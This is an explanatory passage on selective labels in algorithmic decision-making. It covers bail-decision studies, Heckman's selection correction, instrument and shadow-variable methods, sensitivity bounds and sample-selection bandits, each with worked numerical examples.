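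This test is less severe than the assumption-free bounds because it still relies on the model's predictions for defendants whom a strict judge detained but a lenient one would have released. The evidence for relying on them is fairly good. A model trained only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges also predicted accurately for people released by stricter judges. If the stricter judges had used demeanour well, the people they released should have done better than the model predicted. However, nobody knows what the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained would have done if released.

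Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, using the same recorded features. Releasing defendants in the order this model predicted gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever unrecorded facts or moods led judges to depart from their usual pattern seem to have made their decisions worse.

### What judges are trying to achieve

A judge may release a risky defendant for reasons other than misjudging the risk. For example, the defendant may be a single parent whose children would have nobody to look after them. A model can therefore beat judges on one outcome while doing worse on others that judges care about, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias.

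"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" checked the outcomes for which data were available. Releasing the same share of defendants, but choosing them by their predicted risk of failing to appear, would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. The Black and Hispanic share of the jail population would have risen slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, although the model had no data on race. According to the published abstract, a suitable rule can achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities.

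These checks do not cover the single parent's case or the effects of detention on defendants' jobs and families. The simulations also assume that judges always follow the model, but real judges might overrule it. The gains may be smaller elsewhere. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the estimated gains were 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This supports the finding that misprediction is a real problem, but it could still be true that most judges make no such mistakes.

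### Heckman's correction

Contraction evaluates a model. Other methods estimate what would have happened to the rejected cases, and each needs an assumption in place of the missing labels.

James Heckman's method grew out of research on women's employment in the 1970s, as *Endogenous Sample Selection* recounts. Economists wanted to know what wages women could earn, but saw wages only for women who had jobs. The method uses two equations:

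a = 1 if wᵀγ + u > 0, and
y = xᵀβ + e.

The first determines whether a woman works, and the second what she would earn. The terms u and e stand for everything the data leave out. If they have a positive correlation ρ, women who work despite unpromising records tend to earn more than their records suggest. When u and e follow a joint normal distribution, u has variance 1 and e has standard deviation σ, the average wage among working women is

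E[y | x, w, a = 1] = xᵀβ + ρσ·φ(wᵀγ)/Φ(wᵀγ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The last term is the selection bias. The fraction in it equals 0.20 for women with a 90% chance of working, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. If ρσ is $5 an hour, average wages among working women are therefore too high by about $1, $4 and $9 respectively.

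The correction has two steps. The analyst first estimates γ from data on who works, which are available for everyone, and uses it to calculate the fraction for each working woman. The analyst then regresses wages on x and the fraction. The coefficient on the fraction estimates ρσ, and leaving that term out of the prediction gives the expected wage for all women with features x.

The method relies on the normal distribution to describe people whose outcomes nobody saw. In practice it also needs a variable in w that affects selection but not the outcome. Without one, the fraction depends on the same features as the wage and is close to a straight line over much of its range, so the regression can hardly separate selection from the direct effect of the features. A lender also needs a modified version of the second equation because repayment is a yes-or-no outcome.

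### Different decision-makers as an instrument

When cases are randomly assigned to judges, which judge hears a case can affect whether the defendant goes free but is unrelated to the defendant's demeanour or risk. Economists call a variable like this an instrument. Chen and colleagues work out when an instrument reveals the true outcome rate for people with a given record.

Let Z identify the judge, a be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and y be 1 if the defendant would fail to appear. Their formula is

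P(y = 1 | x) = Cov(ay, Z | x) / Cov(a, Z | x).

With two judges, this is the difference in the share of defendants who are released and then fail to appear, divided by the difference in release rates. The judge in the opening example released 70% of defendants, and 10.5% of all defendants were released and failed to appear. If a stricter judge sees similar people and releases 50%, the result depends on whom that judge detains.

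| Stricter judge's release rates | Released and failed, as a share of all defendants | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of composed, 20% of agitated | 6% | (10.5 − 6)/(70 − 50) = 22.5% |
| 100% of composed, none of agitated | 2.5% | (10.5 − 2.5)/(70 − 50) = 40% |

The true rate is 22.5%, so the formula is right in the first row and wrong in the second. In the first row, the stricter judge's release rate is 20 points lower for both kinds of defendant. In the second row, the judges disagree only about agitated defendants, so the formula gives only that group's failure rate.

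The key assumption is therefore that differences in leniency are unrelated to unrecorded risk among people with the same record. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct if this assumption holds and, given their other conditions, only if it holds. They consider it too strong for many applications, and it seems unlikely to hold in court, because judges probably agree about defendants who make a good impression and disagree about the rest.

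When the assumption fails, the instrument still narrows the bounds. Each judge's record gives a range for the same failure rate, and the true rate must lie in all of them. If a third judge released everyone who seemed composed and 80% of those who seemed agitated, 18.5% of all defendants would go free and fail to appear. Only 10% would have unknown outcomes, so the range would shrink from 10.5–40.5% to 18.5–28.5%.

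Chen and colleagues' learning method can use either exact estimates or bounds. With exact estimates for a yes-or-no outcome, it penalises each wrong prediction by the distance between the estimated probability and 50%, so mistakes about people with near-even odds receive only a small penalty.

### A lending test of the opposite approach

Some statisticians use a shadow variable, which is the reverse of an instrument. It must predict the outcome but have no influence on selection among people with the same outcome and the same other features. Bücker looked for one in the German bank's applications and in a second, much larger credit dataset, but found no usable one in either.

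The explanation applies to most lenders. A lender that wants to predict repayment uses every recorded characteristic that helps, so the characteristics that predict repayment influence selection, and those the lender ignores probably don't predict much. A suitable variable would have to predict repayment but be something the lender couldn't see or wasn't allowed to use. Even with such a variable, Bücker shows that a weak link to repayment makes the results very imprecise, and a valid confidence set becomes unbounded as the link disappears.

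### Treating consistent experts as correct

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes with the experts' judgement where the experts agree. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of acceptance, they assume the experts were right to reject it and enter the outcome the experts expected. They can then use inverse-probability weighting on the remaining cases, where acceptance is less rare.

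They tested this on data from the child maltreatment hotline, where workers decide which calls to investigate. The added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model could identify few calls that workers were almost certain to screen out. In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that workers screened out many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls then did poorly on the calls that were screened out, and the added labels largely fixed this. The second test shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but it can't show how often real experts are right.

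The method also doesn't deal with unrecorded information, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. If demeanour leads judges to release some defendants and detain others with the same recorded data, their decisions look inconsistent, so the method adds no labels for those defendants. If experts share a prejudice, they may consistently reject people who would have done well, and the model then learns their mistake from the added labels.

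Another option is to ask experts about individual cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest, when treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It evaluates models separately on patients whose outcomes are known and on those whose outcomes experts had to guess. This prevents good results on the first group from hiding problems in the second, although the guesses may be wrong.

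### Limiting the hidden difference

An analyst may be unwilling to assume that released and detained defendants with the same record are equally risky, but still doubt that they differ enormously. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this view into bounds. Let μ(x) be the outcome rate among accepted people with features x, and π(x) their chance of acceptance. If the rate among rejected people is higher by δ(x), then

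P(y = 1 | x) = μ(x) + (1 − π(x))·δ(x).

The analyst sets limits on δ. In the opening example, 15% of released defendants fail to appear and 30% of defendants are detained. If the rate among detained defendants is between zero and 20 points higher, the overall rate is between 15% and 21%. This range is much narrower than the assumption-free one, but it excludes the true rate of 22.5% because the real difference is 25 points. Limits of zero and 30 points would give a range of 15% to 24%, which includes the true rate.

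A lender might set the limits by looking at whether rejected applicants defaulted on credit from other firms, or by using an instrument such as random assignment to loan officers. When no such evidence is available, Rambachan and colleagues suggest asking how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They call this size the breakdown level.

They applied the approach to personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. An analysis that ignored unrecorded information suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large a hidden difference would make this gap disappear, called the breakdown level, so that readers could judge whether a difference of that size is plausible. Changing the limits on δ also considerably changed which applicants the model classified as high or low risk, so the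 choice of limits could affect who gets a loan.

### When users decide which outcomes a platform sees

In all of these cases, an institution decides whose outcome to observe and could in principle accept more people, but on many websites the users decide. A fundraising platform can recommend a campaign to anyone, but it learns how much a user would give only if the user clicks on the campaign. Recommending campaigns at random doesn't solve the problem, because the platform still sees no donations from people who don't click.

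*Online Learning with Sample Selection Bias* (Singhvi and Singhvi, 2025) models this problem in two stages. The user first decides whether to click, and the outcome, such as the size of a donation, is visible only after a click. Unrecorded facts about the user can affect both the click and the outcome. For instance, someone who cares deeply about animals is more likely to click on a shelter's appeal and likely to give more.

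Heckman's formula shows how this can mislead a platform. Suppose users would give an average of $30 to campaign A and $25 to campaign B. Half of them click on A, and a tenth click on B. If ρσ = $10, the average gift among people who click is about $38 for A and $43 for B. The observed average is therefore higher for B, although users as a whole would give more to A. More clicks would make both averages more precise, but B's would still be higher.

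A platform that cares only about total donations could count every ignored recommendation as a gift of zero, so no outcome would be missing. But a single model would have to predict both clicking and giving, which may depend on different things. USC Marshall's *Increasing Charity Donations*, a summary of the research, gives the example of income, which predicts how much people donate but not necessarily whether they click.

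Singhvi and Singhvi's sample selection bandit models the two stages separately and corrects the second with Heckman's two-step method. It then chooses recommendations optimistically, like the earlier bandit methods. Its regret after T users is of order √T, ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. Singhvi and Singhvi show that algorithms that usually perform well have regret proportional to T in this setting.

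The algorithm also did significantly better than the leading alternatives on synthetic data and on donation data from GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where about one visit in 60 leads to a donation. The guarantee still depends on Heckman's model being a good description of how clicking and giving are related, and no amount of data on people who clicked is enough to fully check this.

Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, use an instrumental variable to correct a related problem they call self-fulfilling bias. Hidden influences distort an algorithm's estimates, which change its decisions and therefore the data it collects next. Their correction recovers the true parameters, and its regret grows at a rate close to logarithmic. It needs a valid instrument, which a platform may be able to create by randomising some feature of its recommendations.

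Palomba (2025) avoids assuming a particular distribution and studies cases where the chance of receiving feedback depends on what the feedback would be, as when mostly very happy or very unhappy customers answer a survey. Suppose product A satisfies 80% of its buyers and product B satisfies 70%. A's satisfied buyers answer 10% of the time and its dissatisfied buyers 40% of the time, while all of B's buyers answer 20% of the time. Satisfied buyers then make up 50% of A's responses and 70% of B's. Palomba proves that in such cases a standard optimistic algorithm can choose the worse option with probability approaching one as the number of trials grows. Palomba's correction uses recorded features to model how the chance of feedback depends on the outcome, and its worst-case regret is again of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.
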